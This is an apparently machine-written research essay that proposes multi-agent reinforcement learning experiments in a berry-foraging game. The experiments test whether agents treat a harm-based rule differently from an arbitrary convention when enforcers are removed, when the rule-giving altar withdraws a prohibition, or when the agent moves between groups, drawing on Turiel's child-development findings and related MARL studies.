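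*OvercookedV2* (2025), a cooking game for testing coordination, gives a practical model for swapping labels. Each of its other-play agents gets a new shuffling of the ingredients at the start of every episode. The berry colors, however, must stay fixed for a population's whole life, or its members could never learn which berries the rules forbid. *OvercookedV2* also notes that other-play requires knowing the symmetries in advance, which is not a problem here because the experimenter builds them in.

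### What to measure

An agent can respond to a rule by following it or by enforcing it. Compliance is the share of opportunities that an agent passes up:

compliance = 1 − (forbidden berries eaten ÷ chances to eat one).

Sanctioning is the share of violators that it punishes:

sanctioning = (marked agents fired at ÷ marked agents that came within range).

The experimenter calculates both measures for each rule and compares the rules. The agent's consumption of permitted berries serves as a baseline, because an agent that hardly ate anything would otherwise look perfectly obedient. The two measures can differ, since an agent might never harm a neighbor yet ignore others who do.

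It is cleaner to measure compliance and sanctioning in separate populations. If the learners do the punishing, they may come to punish one violation more often, and that alone would make compliance differ. Enforcers that follow a fixed program are better for studying compliance because they can punish both violations at the same rate. To study sanctioning, the experimenter has to give the learners the beam and change the reward for hitting a marked agent. In the original game, this reward was larger than the penalty for firing, whichever marked agent was hit, so enforcers had no reason to be selective. If the reward fell from 35 points to 20, it would only offset the penalty, and a preference for punishing one kind of violation could then affect whom the learners punish.

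### Working out the payoffs

Suppose each violation gains the agent g = 2 points. Eating the harmful berry also makes the neighbor lose h = 6 points. Programmed enforcers punish either violation with probability p = 0.2 by taking s = 35 points from the agent. The expected sanction is 0.2 × 35 = 7 points, so each violation is worth 2 − 7 = −5 points, and a selfish agent that has learned this leaves both berries alone. Without enforcers, each violation is worth 2 points, and the same agent will eat both berries once it discovers the change, which may take a while.

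Now suppose that an agent also counts its neighbor's reward, multiplied by a number w, the other-regarding weight. The harmful berry is then worth

g − ps − wh

to it, and without punishment g − wh, or 2 − 6w. The agent leaves the harmful berry alone if w exceeds g/h = 1/3. The harmless berry is still worth 2 points, so it eats that one.

| Weight w | Harmful berry, punished | Harmless berry, punished | Harmful berry, unpunished | Harmless berry, unpunished |
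|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | −5 | +2 | +2 |
| 0.2 | −6.2 | −5 | +0.8 | +2 |
| 0.5 | −8 | −5 | −1 | +2 |

While the enforcers are active, every agent in the table should obey both rules, so we can't infer w from compliance in a well-policed group. A weight of 0.2 is too small to prevent harm by itself, but it makes a difference where enforcement is weak. An agent with this weight needs only a 2.3 percent chance of punishment to avoid the harmful berry, compared with 5.7 percent for the harmless one.

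Learning agents seem to respond to thresholds of this kind. Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, gave 64 agents artificial genes and made each agent weight another's payoff in proportion to the genes they shared. The agents then played Prisoner's Dilemmas, in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff but raises the other player's by more. They learned to cooperate when the weight exceeded the loss divided by the gain, as Hamilton's rule in biology predicts, and without the weights they all defected. The condition w > g/h has the same form, because an agent that leaves the harmful berry alone gives up 2 points and saves its neighbor 6.

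In more complicated games, the threshold has to be measured. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, started with seven agents that had learned to be selfish and made them share more and more of their rewards. In a game about overharvesting apples, full cooperation appeared when each agent kept 29 percent of its reward and split the rest equally, but not when it kept 33 percent. In a game about cleaning a river, full cooperation appeared when each agent kept 25 percent. On the scale used here, the required w was between 0.33 and 0.4 for the apple game and between 0.4 and 0.5 for the river game. These estimates come from five training runs per setting, and agents that had not first learned to be selfish could cooperate with a somewhat lower w. An experimenter should therefore choose weights well away from the calculated threshold.

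All these calculations assume that lost reward can stand for harm, though the design does not require that anything suffers when reward falls. *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) instead records harm to a character separately from the agent's reward for completing its task, across 98 variations of the trolley problem. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (2021) treats another agent as better off when it has more choices. Lost reward is convenient because the victims learn from it and can change their behavior. But it also means that a sanction of 35 points counts as nearly six times as much harm as the act it punishes.

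### A distinction that is either missing or built in

The payoffs create a dilemma. With w = 0, the two berries are worth the same to the eater, so the best policy does not distinguish between them. With w = 0.5, the agent avoids the harmful berry and eats the harmless one when nobody punishes it, much as Turiel's findings with children would suggest. But it does so because the designer included the neighbor's points in its reward, which makes the harmful berry worth 2 − 3 = −1, so the experiment would only confirm that the agent avoids a negative reward.

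Much of the work on moral learning agents falls on the second side of this dilemma. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, describe a trend toward treating moral good as another goal to write into an agent's reward, and they complain that the criteria for calling the resulting behavior moral are often unclear. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, for example, wrote rewards based on several moral theories and had the resulting agents play one another in repeated dilemmas. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting gains a player 1 point and costs the opponent 2, so the threshold for w is 1/2. Their "Utilitarian" agent receives the sum of both players' payoffs, which amounts to w = 1, so its reward favors cooperation in every round.

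Their "Deontological" agent loses 5 points whenever it defects against an opponent that cooperated in the previous round, and otherwise receives nothing. This penalty doesn't depend on what the opponent loses. If the same penalty applied to eating a blue berry, the agent would learn to avoid blue berries just as strongly. A sequel, *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024), adds a "Malicious Deontological" agent that receives a bonus for defecting in the same situation.

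*Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* (Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri, 2025) applies the philosopher John Rawls's principle that an unequal society should give priority to its worst-off members. Its RAWL·E agents forage for berries and can throw them to one another. An agent earns 0.8 for eating a berry and 0.5 for throwing one. It earns an extra 0.4 when it improves the position of the worst-off agent, and loses 0.4 when it could have done so but did something else. If only throwing would help the worst-off agent, throwing therefore earns 0.9 and eating earns 0.4. Woodgate and colleagues report that societies of these agents were fairer and lasted longer than societies without this adjustment to the reward.

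Building in values is fine if the aim is to see what agents with those values do together, but it means these studies can't show that learners would arrive at the values themselves.

The dilemma is a little less strict for sanctioning, because setting w does not specify whom the agent should punish. Take an enforcer with w = 0.5 in the version where the reward for punishing just offsets the points lost by firing. Hitting a violator takes 35 points from it, and half of that loss, 17.5 points, is subtracted from the enforcer's reward. Each harmful act that the punishment prevents would have given the violator 2 points and taken 6 from somebody else, so preventing it is worth 0.5 × (6 − 2) = 2 points to the enforcer. Ignoring any later sanctions, punishing harm is worthwhile if it prevents at least nine such acts. Punishing the harmless violation is never worthwhile, because eating the berry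 benefits the violator and harms nobody else. A far-sighted agent would therefore enforce the harm rule and might ignore the arbitrary one, without being programmed to do so. Real learners might not find this policy, because its benefits come long after the shot.

### Where concern for others could come from

One way around the dilemma is to let agents meet repeatedly. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) describes both natural selection and reinforcement learning as drifting from cooperation to defection unless another mechanism prevents it, and proposes concern for the future as one such mechanism. In the berry game, even a selfish enforcer has a small stake in the harm rule. With eight agents, it might be the next victim of a harmful act about one time in seven, so each act it prevents saves it 6/7 of a point on average. Preventing a harmless violation saves it nothing. Victims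 could also learn to strike back, as the children in the Santa Cruz preschools did.

Reputation could have a similar effect. Tennant and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi in which purely selfish agents came to cooperate when they could choose their partners. These mechanisms are realistic, but if victims retaliate or former partners stay away, the harmful berry carries a penalty that the harmless one lacks, and the two rules are no longer matched. The agent then avoids harm to escape the penalty, which is how Kohlberg described young children.

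The designer could evolve w instead of choosing it. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) gave each agent a small network that turned every player's recent rewards into an extra reward for the agent, and evolved that network while the agent learned. When agents had their own reward networks and met at random, the method helped little in a harvesting game and not at all in a river-cleaning game. Wang and colleagues write that the networks tended to evolve selfishly. Cooperation emerged when cooperative agents mostly met one another, or when all five players in a game shared one reward network and selection favored the networks whose groups earned the most.

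This is an improvement because nobody specified the final weights, but the designers still supplied the other players' rewards as an input and decided what counted as success. In the berry example, selecting for the group's total would count the harmful berry as a loss of 4 points and the harmless one as a gain of 2, so the selection rule would already penalize harm before any agent had evolved. Selecting for individual success avoids this problem, but the evidence from Wang and colleagues suggests that it requires cooperators to find each other. Tuning such weights by hand is still more common. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) chooses its social weights by trying out settings before the final runs, even though its agents don't observe one another's rewards.

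The remaining possibility is to make agents depend on each other's welfare. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, trained agents to keep their own internal state healthy. Observing a partner's distress was not enough to make these agents help. They helped only when that distress directly worsened their own state. However, the designers built in this link between the two states, so it is w in another form.

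Willis and colleagues found that an agent's own reward can depend on helping others, even though nobody had written concern for others into it. In their mushroom game, a red mushroom gives 1 point to the agent that eats it, and a green one gives 2 points to be shared among all five players. An agent that eats green gets fewer points at first, but eating a mushroom makes more of the same color grow, so the agent profits later when others eat green too. The learning algorithm missed this benefit unless training began with a single player and added the others gradually.

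The berry game could include something similar, for instance by making berries grow back faster around agents that are doing well. If the eater eventually loses k points for every point a neighbor loses, the harmful berry is worth 2 − 6k without punishment. A purely selfish agent does better to leave it alone once k exceeds 1/3, the same threshold as for w. But this agent avoids harming its neighbor for the same reason it would avoid poison. To test whether it had learned anything more than self-interest, the experimenter would have to stop the neighbor's losses from affecting the agent and see whether it still avoided the harmful berry.

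Each way around the dilemma has a drawback, so the experiment should include both as controls. Populations with w = 0, no dependence on one another and programmed enforcers should treat the berries alike. If they don't, the matching has failed. Populations with w = 0.5 should still distinguish the berries once punishment stops, which would show that the measures can detect a distinction. The populations of most interest are those whose members start out selfish and depend on one another, because they haven't been programmed to care about a neighbor's loss.

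## Removing the enforcers to test authority independence

The obvious way to find out whether agents obey a rule only because of the enforcers is to take the enforcers away. With the two forbidden berries, one harmful to a neighbor and one harmless, the test has four steps:

1. Train each population with programmed enforcers that punish both violations at the same rate, until its members nearly always obey both rules.
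2. Remove the enforcers, or leave them where they are and switch off their beams.
3. Let the agents carry on, and record how often they take an opportunity to break each rule.
4. Compare how far violations of the two rules rise.

The first step matters because a population that never learned one of the rules cannot show whether it would drop that rule.

In the second step, removing the enforcers lets the agents see that something has changed, but it also makes the map less crowded. Disabling only the beams leaves everything looking the same, so an agent has to break a rule to discover that nothing happens.

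The result is a difference between two differences:

D = (rise in harmless violations) − (rise in harmful violations).

Suppose trained agents break each rule at 2 percent of their opportunities because they sometimes try actions at random. After the enforcers are removed, selfish agents with the payoffs worked out earlier should learn to eat both berries nearly every time, so both rates rise to about 98 percent and D is zero. Agents with an other-regarding weight of 0.5, above the threshold of one third, should start eating only the harmless berry, which gives a D of 96 percentage points. This is a proposed experiment, and all its numbers are illustrative.

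### Habits that outlast the enforcers

An agent may keep obeying a rule only because it hasn't found out that the enforcers are gone. Psychologists use the term extinction for the gradual loss of a learned behavior after the reward or punishment that maintained it stops. Extinction is the main thing that could mislead the experimenter here, because an agent that is still partway through it looks like one that follows the rule on principle.

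Take a selfish agent that keeps an estimate V of what eating a forbidden berry is worth. After each try, it moves the estimate a tenth of the way toward the reward r that it just received:

V ← V + 0.1 × (r − V).

Under punishment a violation was worth −5 points on average, so the estimate starts there. Without enforcers a violation pays 2 points. The first unpunished try raises the estimate to −4.3, the second raises it to −3.67, and after n tries it stands at

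V = 2 − 7 × 0.9ⁿ.

Leaving the berry alone has a value of zero, so the agent will prefer eating it once V rises above zero, which takes 12 tries. Until then, the agent expects violations to be punished and rarely tries one. If it tries one at random every 50 opportunities, it will need about 600 opportunities to learn that the punishment has stopped. During that time it will almost always obey both rules, even though nobody is enforcing them.

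The other cases in this table show that the delay is not always the same for both berries. If it were, it would do little damage.

| Agent and berry | Value under punishment | Value without it | Tries needed | Opportunities needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish, either berry | −5 | +2 | 12 | 600 |
| Selfish, but enforcers punished the harmful berry twice as often | −12 | +2 | 19 | 950 |
| w = 0.2, harmful berry | −6.2 | +0.8 | 21 | 1,050 |
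| w = 0.5, harmful berry | −8 | −1 | never | never |

If the experimenter stops after 800 opportunities, the first three rows could be misleading. At that point, the agent with a weight of 0.2 and the selfish agent whose enforcers were stricter about harm have both given up the rule about the harmless berry but still obey the one about harm. Their behavior is identical, even though the first agent gives its neighbor's welfare a little weight and the second gives it none. By 2,000 opportunities, both agents should have abandoned both rules. A lasting difference between the rules is therefore much better evidence than a delay in abandoning one of them.

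Chance can also produce a delay. Agents make exploratory tries at random, so the number of opportunities before the twelfth try varies from agent to agent, with a standard deviation of about 170. A perfectly selfish agent could easily drop one rule a couple of hundred opportunities before the other, which is a good reason to average over many populations.

A neural network doesn't store a single number for each berry, so we shouldn't expect exactly 600 opportunities in a real run. But the same problem applies, because an agent that rarely tries something gets little evidence that the consequences have changed.

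### Making the change easy to notice

One remedy is to freeze the network's weights, which stops learning, but give the agent a memory that carries information from one step to the next. The agent can then react to earlier events in the episode without slowly unlearning its old behavior. Its training should also mix episodes with and without enforcers, because an agent that has always lived with enforcers has never learned what their absence means.

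An agent that infers whether enforcers are present could adapt much faster. Suppose it cannot see them and initially considers episodes with and without enforcers equally likely. Enforcers miss a violation 80 percent of the time, so each unpunished violation multiplies the odds that they are present by 0.8. If q is the probability that they are present, either violation has an expected value of 2 − 7q for a selfish agent, which is positive when q is below 2/7. It takes five unpunished violations for q to fall that far, whereas the slow learner needs twelve to adapt. An agent that can see whether enforcers are present may adapt without first committing any unpunished violations.

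If agents spend half of the mixed training eating both berries unpunished, the test only repeats what they have already practiced. It would be better to add practice rules about other harmless berries and enforce them in only some episodes, while always enforcing the two rules of interest. The agents could then learn that breaking rules goes unpunished when the enforcers leave, and the test would show whether they extend this lesson to both berries. An agent that gives weight to its neighbor's losses would have a reason not to extend it to the harmful berry. Four out of five of its harmful acts went unpunished in training, so it could have learned that harmful acts are not worthwhile even without punishment.

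The table also shows why the two rules need matching histories of punishment. Programming the enforcers to treat both violations alike helps, but luck and the agents' own choices can still make the histories differ. The experimenter should count the sanctions each agent received for each violation. Where the counts differ, extra training episodes can even them out before the test.

Finally, the victims must not be able to strike back, as children in the Santa Cruz preschools sometimes did. If a victim hits back with a probability of only 10 percent, and a hit takes away the usual 35 points, the harmful berry is worth 2 − 3.5 = −1.5 to a selfish agent, while the harmless one is still worth 2. The selfish agent will then eat only the harmless berry, just as an agent that cared about its neighbor would. The neighbors should therefore have no beams during the test, and they should follow a fixed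 program so that they can't learn to avoid whoever harmed them.

### Agents that obey every rule

An agent could pass all these checks and still leave the harmful berry alone after thousands of chances to eat it unpunished, simply because it dislikes breaking rules.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents work this way, with a built-in penalty for breaking any rule they believe in. If the penalty is 3 points and the agent is certain of both rules, either berry is worth 2 − 3 = −1 to it. Removing the enforcers changes nothing, since the agent's obedience never depended on them. The agent would lose confidence in a rule if it saw others breaking it, but it would have to be less than two-thirds sure of the rule before a 2-point berry outweighed the expected penalty. As long as its neighbors keep obeying, it will probably obey too.

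This penalty resembles guilt. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of definitions of morality, some philosophers held that people who break a moral rule punish themselves with guilt or shame. In these agents, however, the penalty applies to every rule. An experimenter who tested only the harm rule would conclude that the agents had moral convictions, even though they treat the rule about blue berries the same way. D is zero for these agents, as it is for selfish ones, so only the difference between the rules can count as evidence.

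Many people also follow arbitrary rules when no one is there to punish them. *Why people follow rules* describes four series of online experiments with 14,034 English-speaking participants. In the baseline experiments, 55 to 70 percent followed an arbitrary rule that left them worse off, although they were alone and anonymous and breaking it hurt nobody. Concern for others and outside incentives increased compliance, but unconditional rule-following and expectations about what others do and approve of explained most of it. More than half of these participants would therefore pass a test that checked only whether they obeyed when no one was there to punish them, even though nobody would call their view of the rule moral in Turiel's sense.

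### Punishment, observation and permission

In Turiel's authority question, the teacher gives permission but is still in the room and still has the power to punish. Turiel never asked children what they would do if the punishments stopped.

The removal of enforcers can therefore confuse three kinds of independence:

| The agent still avoids the act when... | What the experimenter changes | What the experimenter leaves alone |
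|---|---|---|
| nobody will punish it | The beams stop working | Others can see the violation, and the rule still stands |
| nobody can see it | A screen hides the violator and its mark | Violations still cost 35 points at the usual rate, and the rule still stands |
| the authority permits it | The rule-giver withdraws the prohibition | The enforcers remain, with working beams, and others can see |

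The middle row needs care because agents can't aim a beam at a violator they can't see, so hiding an act in the ordinary game also prevents punishment. To separate observation from punishment, the environment would have to subtract the points itself, like an automatic fine. The matching also requires a second agent to be nearby whenever an agent eats either forbidden berry. This second agent would have to be behind the screen, losing points without seeing who was responsible.

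For a selfish agent with accurate expectations, only the first row should matter, because observation and permission affect its reward only by changing its chance of punishment. A child may respond differently to each of the three, and may think a conventional rule applies even when no one is there to enforce it. For example, a boy might think it wrong to wear pajamas to school even when the teacher is out ill, because the rule still applies, but fine if she announces a pajama day.

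In Kohlberg's view, young children call an act wrong only because it leads to punishment. Permission normally removes that threat, so they should accept both acts once the teacher allows them. Removing the enforcers is a fair test of this view but a poor substitute for Turiel's question, because an act can go unpunished without being permitted.

### What infants expect when a leader leaves

Psychologists have already tested infants, who cannot answer questions, by removing an authority figure. Margoni, Baillargeon and Surian (2018), in *Infants distinguish between leaders and bullies*, showed 21-month-olds cartoons in which three characters played ball until a fourth arrived. In one version, the three bowed to her and gave her the ball. In the other, she hit each of them with a stick and took it. In both versions, she then came back and announced that it was time for bed, the three went into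 a house, and she left. In alternating trials, the infants saw the three either stay inside and close their eyes or go straight back out to the field.

Infants tend to look longer at events they don't expect. The table gives average looking times in seconds, with 32 infants in each of the first two rows (two experiments combined) and 16 in each of the others.

| Who gave the order | Looking time if the three disobeyed | Looking time if they obeyed | What the infants seemed to expect |
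|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, who then left | 46.9 | 35.3 | Obedience |
| Bully, who then left | 42.3 | 45.1 | Neither |
| Bully, who stayed | 44.0 | 35.1 | Obedience |
| Friendly character without power, who then left | 35.7 | 42.5 | Disobedience |

Margoni and colleagues conclude that the infants distinguished power based on respect from power based on fear. The last two rows rule out a simpler explanation, that infants expect obedience whenever the characters have got along well. The samples are small, and finding no difference in looking times for the absent bully doesn't show that there was none. Still, the leader result appeared in both experiments, including the one in which the leader and the bully looked identical.

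The leader result also shows why removing the enforcer may not be enough to test authority independence. Infants expected the order to be obeyed after the leader left, even though an order to go to bed depends almost entirely on authority. If she had come back and said that everyone could play again, nobody would think it wrong to leave the house. Adding that scene, which the study did not include, and a matching one in which she lifts an order not to hit anyone would bring the experiment much closer to Turiel's question.

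The infants revealed what they expected other characters to do, not how they would act themselves. A learning agent could provide a similar measure if it also learned to predict its neighbors' actions. Its surprise at a neighbor's action is −ln q, where q is the probability it gave that action. An agent that gives obedience a probability of 0.9 scores about 0.1 when the neighbor obeys and 2.3 when it doesn't. The experimenter could compare this surprise for the two berries after removing the enforcers. A large difference would show that the agent had learned something about how its neighbors treat the rules, but not that it cared about either rule.

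### A rule-giver that can change the rules

Testing the effect of permission requires a game with an authority that agents can consult. Trivedi, Chandak and colleagues built something close to one in *Altared Environments*. Their game is a version of Allelopathic Harvest, the planting game in which everyone gains if the group settles on one color of berry. The map has an "altar" at its center, a three-by-three patch that displays the approved color. An agent that steps onto the altar stores that color in a memory slot.

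An agent hit by the beam lost 10 points. *Altared Environments* compares three conditions. In the free sanctioning condition, firing did not change the shooter's score. In the hidden rule condition, the shooter lost 10 points for hitting an agent that had last planted red and gained 10 for hitting any other agent. The altar condition had the same payoffs, and the altar displayed red.

The altar groups collected the most reward, counting berries and the penalties for being hit but not what the shooters gained or lost. The hidden-rule groups came second. In both, over 95 percent of the berries were red halfway through an episode, while the agents with free sanctioning never settled on a color. Late in training, agents in the hidden-rule groups largely stopped punishing anyone, and some ate without planting, while agents in the altar groups punished more and more of the right targets.

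Groups did better with an altar than without one. Trivedi and colleagues suggest that the altar helped the agents connect the rule with the rewards for enforcing it. That is possible, but the altar showed red throughout the experiments, so an agent could have learned to punish everyone who didn't plant red without ever using the display. Nobody changed or withdrew the rule, so the experiments don't show whether the agents would have changed their behavior in response.

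To test how agents respond to permission, the experimenter would use the altar to display a list of forbidden berries, and programmed enforcers would punish agents for eating any berry on it. During training, the experimenter would add and remove practice berries so that the agents could learn that the list changes and that the enforcers follow it. The harmful berry and the harmless test berry would stay on the list throughout training. The experimenter would then freeze the agents' weights and remove one of these two berries, while the enforcers continued to punish other violations. A separate run would remove the other berry for comparison. Only opportunities to eat the removed berry after an agent has visited the updated altar should count, because before then the agent can't respond to the permission.

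The table below compares this test with the removal of enforcers for four kinds of agent. "Respects rules" means that the agent receives an internal penalty of 3 points for eating a berry that the altar forbids.

| Agent | Enforcers gone, rule stands: harmful berry | Enforcers gone, rule stands: harmless berry | Rule withdrawn: harmful berry | Rule withdrawn: harmless berry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
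| Selfish | Eats | Eats | Eats | Eats |
| Respects rules | Leaves | Leaves | Eats | Eats |
| Cares about others (w = 0.5) | Leaves | Eats | Leaves | Eats |
| Does both | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves | Eats |

The agent in the last row is the closest to Turiel's children, who objected to pajamas at school only while the rule stood. It obeys both rules when the enforcers leave, so D is zero, and the enforcer-removal test can't distinguish it from an agent that respects rules but has no concern for anyone. Only withdrawing the prohibition tells them apart. Both tests are worth running because together they distinguish all four agents.

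A selfish agent may use the altar only to predict whether the enforcers will fire. This isn't a flaw in the design, because a child who hears that the teacher allows pajamas also expects no trouble for wearing them. The experiment tests whether the agent has any other reason to avoid the harmful berry once the threat is gone.

A useful control would be a second altar that looks much like the first but that the enforcers ignore. If agents respond to the real altar and disregard the decoy, they are responding to an authority and not just to a change in their surroundings. There is some reason to think agents could learn this. *Normative Modules* (2024) describes an architecture for generative agents, which use a language model to decide what to do, and reports that agents with the added module were quicker to work out which institution was authoritative and to align their behavior with it.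 Agents that were not trained on text would have to learn which altar is authoritative from the enforcers' behavior alone.

These projects want agents to follow their institutions. Gillian Hadfield, one of the altar paper's authors, argues for this in a talk, *Alignment is social* (2025). She wants AI systems to adapt when a society's norms change, instead of carrying a fixed set of values. For the harmless berry this is what Turiel's children would do as well. But if the altar stopped forbidding the harmful berry and the agents duly began to eat it, they would have adapted perfectly and failed the test of authority independence. An agent that passes has to treat the altar as decisive about one berry and irrelevant to the other. (Even people don't always do so, since in some adult studies an authority's approval makes a harm acceptable.)

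### Conventions that people won't drop

Permission doesn't always make a conventional violation acceptable to people, which also complicates the prediction for the harmless berry. Children and adults judge that some conventional violations would be wrong even if the convention no longer existed, a puzzle that Dahl and Waltzer (2019) set out to resolve in *Constraints on Conventions*. The four-year-olds questioned by Yucel and colleagues fit this description, since they often rejected conventional violations even when the teacher permitted them.

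An agent may keep avoiding a conventional violation after the authority has dropped the rule without having mistaken the violation for a moral one. In Allelopathic Harvest, for example, if red stopped being the altar's approved color when nearly every bush was already red, planting green would still slow down everybody's harvest. The old convention would then have a practical justification, so avoiding green would make sense even for an agent that paid close attention to the altar.

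The harmless berry avoids this problem because nobody's payoff depends on who eats it, before or after the rule disappears. If frozen agents that have visited the altar still don't eat this berry, the most likely reasons are that they are generally reluctant to break rules or that they never learned what the altar means. The practice berries can distinguish these explanations, because agents that understand the altar will start eating a practice berry as soon as it comes off the list. If the agents don't, the experimenter shouldn't interpret their response to the harmful berry either.

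## Moving agents between groups to test generality

The altar changes a rule where the agent already is. When Turiel's interviewers asked about a distant town or a foreign country, they changed the place and left the local rule alone, so the matching experiment has to move the agent. This design is also a proposal, with illustrative numbers.

Four training groups all forbid the harmful berry. Each also forbids one harmless berry of its own: blue in the first group, yellow in the second, and so on. An agent spends equal time in each group and then moves to a fifth, whose enforcers punish none of these violations. They should still punish something, such as eating white berries, because moving to a group that punished nothing would only repeat the enforcer-removal test. The experimenter freezes the agent's weights before the move but leaves its memory working. After the move, the experimenter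 records which berries the agent still avoids and which new neighbors it fires at for eating them.

An agent that resembled Turiel's children would start eating blue berries but keep avoiding the harmful one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Turiel held that conventions differ from place to place and help a group's members coordinate. A newcomer therefore has little reason to keep a convention that nobody around it follows, but it still has reason to avoid harm, which hurts the victim in any group.

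### A learner that only counts

Unfortunately, an agent could show this pattern without any sensitivity to harm. By the time it moves, it has met the harm rule in four groups out of four and the blue rule in one out of four. A learner that merely counts could estimate the probability that the fifth group has a given rule as

(groups with the rule + 1) ÷ (groups visited + 2).

The extra numbers represent one imaginary group with the rule and one without, which keep the learner from becoming certain after a few cases. The estimate is 5/6 for the harm rule and 2/6 for the blue rule. The agent therefore expects the harm rule to hold in the new group and the blue rule not to, even though the calculation doesn't include anyone's losses.

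With the payoffs used earlier, a selfish agent that assigns probability q to a rule's existence expects 2 − 7q points from breaking it. On arrival, it expects about −3.8 points from eating the harmful berry and about −0.3 from eating the blue one, so it avoids both. It learns more only when it tries one at random, and each unpunished violation multiplies its odds that the rule exists by 0.8. The blue berry becomes worth eating after two such violations, and the harmful berry after twelve. If the agent tries each berry once in 50 opportunities, it abandons the blue rule after about 100 opportunities and the harm rule after about 600. If the experiment stopped after 300, the agent would appear to have dropped its old convention but kept its moral rule.

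Raising the reward slightly, to 3 points for every berry, would make the resemblance even closer. Eating the blue berry would be worth about +0.7 on arrival and eating the harmful berry about −2.8, so a purely selfish agent would show the moral pattern at its first meal by eating the blue berry and avoiding the harmful one.

Training the agent in a single group would remove this bias. The agent would have encountered each rule in one group out of one, so it would give both rules a probability of 2/3 and abandon either after eight unpunished violations. But it would never have seen rules differ between groups, so it would have had no chance to learn that some rules are local. If it kept both rules after the move, the most likely explanation would be that it had been trained in only one group.

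### Inferring generality from agreement

People seem to make a similar inference. *Rational learners and metaethics* (Ayars and Nichols, 2020) reports several experiments in which people used agreement about a claim to judge whether it was true for everyone or only relative to some point of view. *The Meta-Wisdom of Crowds* (Sytsma, Muldoon and Nichols) summarizes the effect: people are more likely to treat a moral claim as universal when they hear that the vast majority agree with it than when only a bare majority do. Americans tend to treat the wrongness of bank robbery as universal, but not the wrongness of abortion or euthanasia, on which they disagree.

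Ayars and Nichols regard this as a reasonable use of evidence. It belongs to a wider project, which *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, by Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, bases on the "size principle" from research on word learning. According to this principle, when several hypotheses fit the examples, a learner should favor the one that covers the fewest cases, and more strongly as the examples accumulate. If a rule applied to everybody, it would be a suspicious coincidence for every known violator to come from one small group.

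*Rational learners and parochial norms* (Partington, Nichols and Kushnir, 2023) tested this on 480 adults with a rule unrelated to harm. Participants saw an island inhabited by two made-up peoples, the Hibbles and the Glerks. About 35 percent of each group wore a ribbon. A video then picked out four ribbon-wearers from one group and labeled each as breaking a rule. The experimenters varied that group's share of the island's population, and in one condition it was the only group. Participants then judged whether the rule also applied to a member of the other group and to a purple, spiky visitor from elsewhere called a Zorg.

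| Violators' group as a share of the island | Judged that the rule applied to the visitor |
|---|---|
| 20 percent | 42 percent |
| 50 percent | 48 percent |
| 80 percent | 53 percent |
| 100 percent | 72 percent |

The ribbon was equally harmless in every row, yet its rule looked more general as the violators' group grew. Judgments about the other group also rose, from 28 percent to 48 percent across the first three rows. In a second study with 120 children, seven- and eight-year-olds were also more likely to treat the rule as local when the violators came from a small minority. Five- and six-year-olds mostly applied it to everyone either way.

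Partington and colleagues conclude from the ribbon results that people start with a bias toward general rules. This complicates May's description, in a review of Nichols's work, of learners as tending to assume that a rule is narrow unless they receive evidence otherwise. When four violators all come from a group that makes up a fifth of the island, the size principle favors the local rule by 5⁴, or 625, to 1. A learner with no initial preference should therefore almost never extend the rule to the other group, but more than a quarter of the adults did. A neural network might start with a bias in either direction, so the experimenter would have to measure it with practice rules about harmless berries.

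Agreement is also weaker evidence when the people who agree have influenced one another. Becklloyd and Sytsma (2019), in *Simulating Metaethics*, object that the argument from consensus assumes largely independent beliefs, but learning from consensus makes beliefs less so. The simulations by Sytsma and colleagues show how strong this feedback can be. Each of 1,000 simulated individuals held one of two opposing opinions and was either a universalist or a relativist. Universalists switched to any view that at least 70 percent seemed to hold, and relativists did not. Relativists became universalists when they saw 95 percent agreement, and universalists became relativists when opinion was nearly evenly split. Populations that began entirely universalist converged quickly on one opinion unless the initial split was almost even. Those that began entirely relativist converged only when less than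 32 or more than 64 percent initially held the first opinion.

The same problem would arise if the four training groups exchanged members or started from copies of one network. Their agreement could then come from a single source, and counting it as one case would lower the estimate for the harm rule from 5/6 to 2/3. In the proposed experiment, the experimenter programs all the rules, so they do have a single source and agreement among the groups is no evidence that harm matters. It would be evidence if the groups made their own rules and each came to forbid the harmful berry because of the losses it caused.

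### Crossing harm with agreement

The remedy is to vary harm independently of how many groups forbid a berry. This requires four forbidden berries, two that harm a neighbor and two that are harmless. All four training groups forbid the same harmful berry and the same harmless one, and only one group forbids the other two. The fifth group doesn't punish eating any of them.

The table shows how many unpunished violations in the fifth group it would take before each of three agents began to eat each berry freely. One agent is selfish, and the other two have an other-regarding weight w.

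| Forbidden berry | Selfish | w = 0.2 | w = 0.5 | What it would mean if the agent kept the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, all four groups | 12 | 17 | never | Harm or agreement could explain it |
| Harmful, one group | 2 | 7 | never | Harm matters to the agent without broad agreement |
| Harmless, all four groups | 12 | 12 | 12 | Agreement alone makes a rule look general |
| Harmless, one group | 2 | 2 | 2 | The agent is slow to give up any rule |

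The original test used only the first and last rows, in which a selfish agent gives up one rule after 12 violations and the other after 2. The middle rows distinguish between the explanations. A selfish learner that counts keeps the universal rule about a harmless berry longer than the local rule about a harmful berry, while an agent with a weight of 0.5 eventually drops the rule about the harmless berry but never drops the rule about the harmful one.

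The test should compare rules that the same number of groups enforce. Agents are punished more for eating a berry that four groups forbid than for eating one that a single group forbids, so the difference between the first two rows could come from the amount of punishment as well as from agreement among groups. When the same number of groups forbid the harmful and the harmless berry, agents can have matching punishment histories for both, and a lasting difference in how they treat the two berries then points to harm. The neighbors must again be programmed and unarmed.

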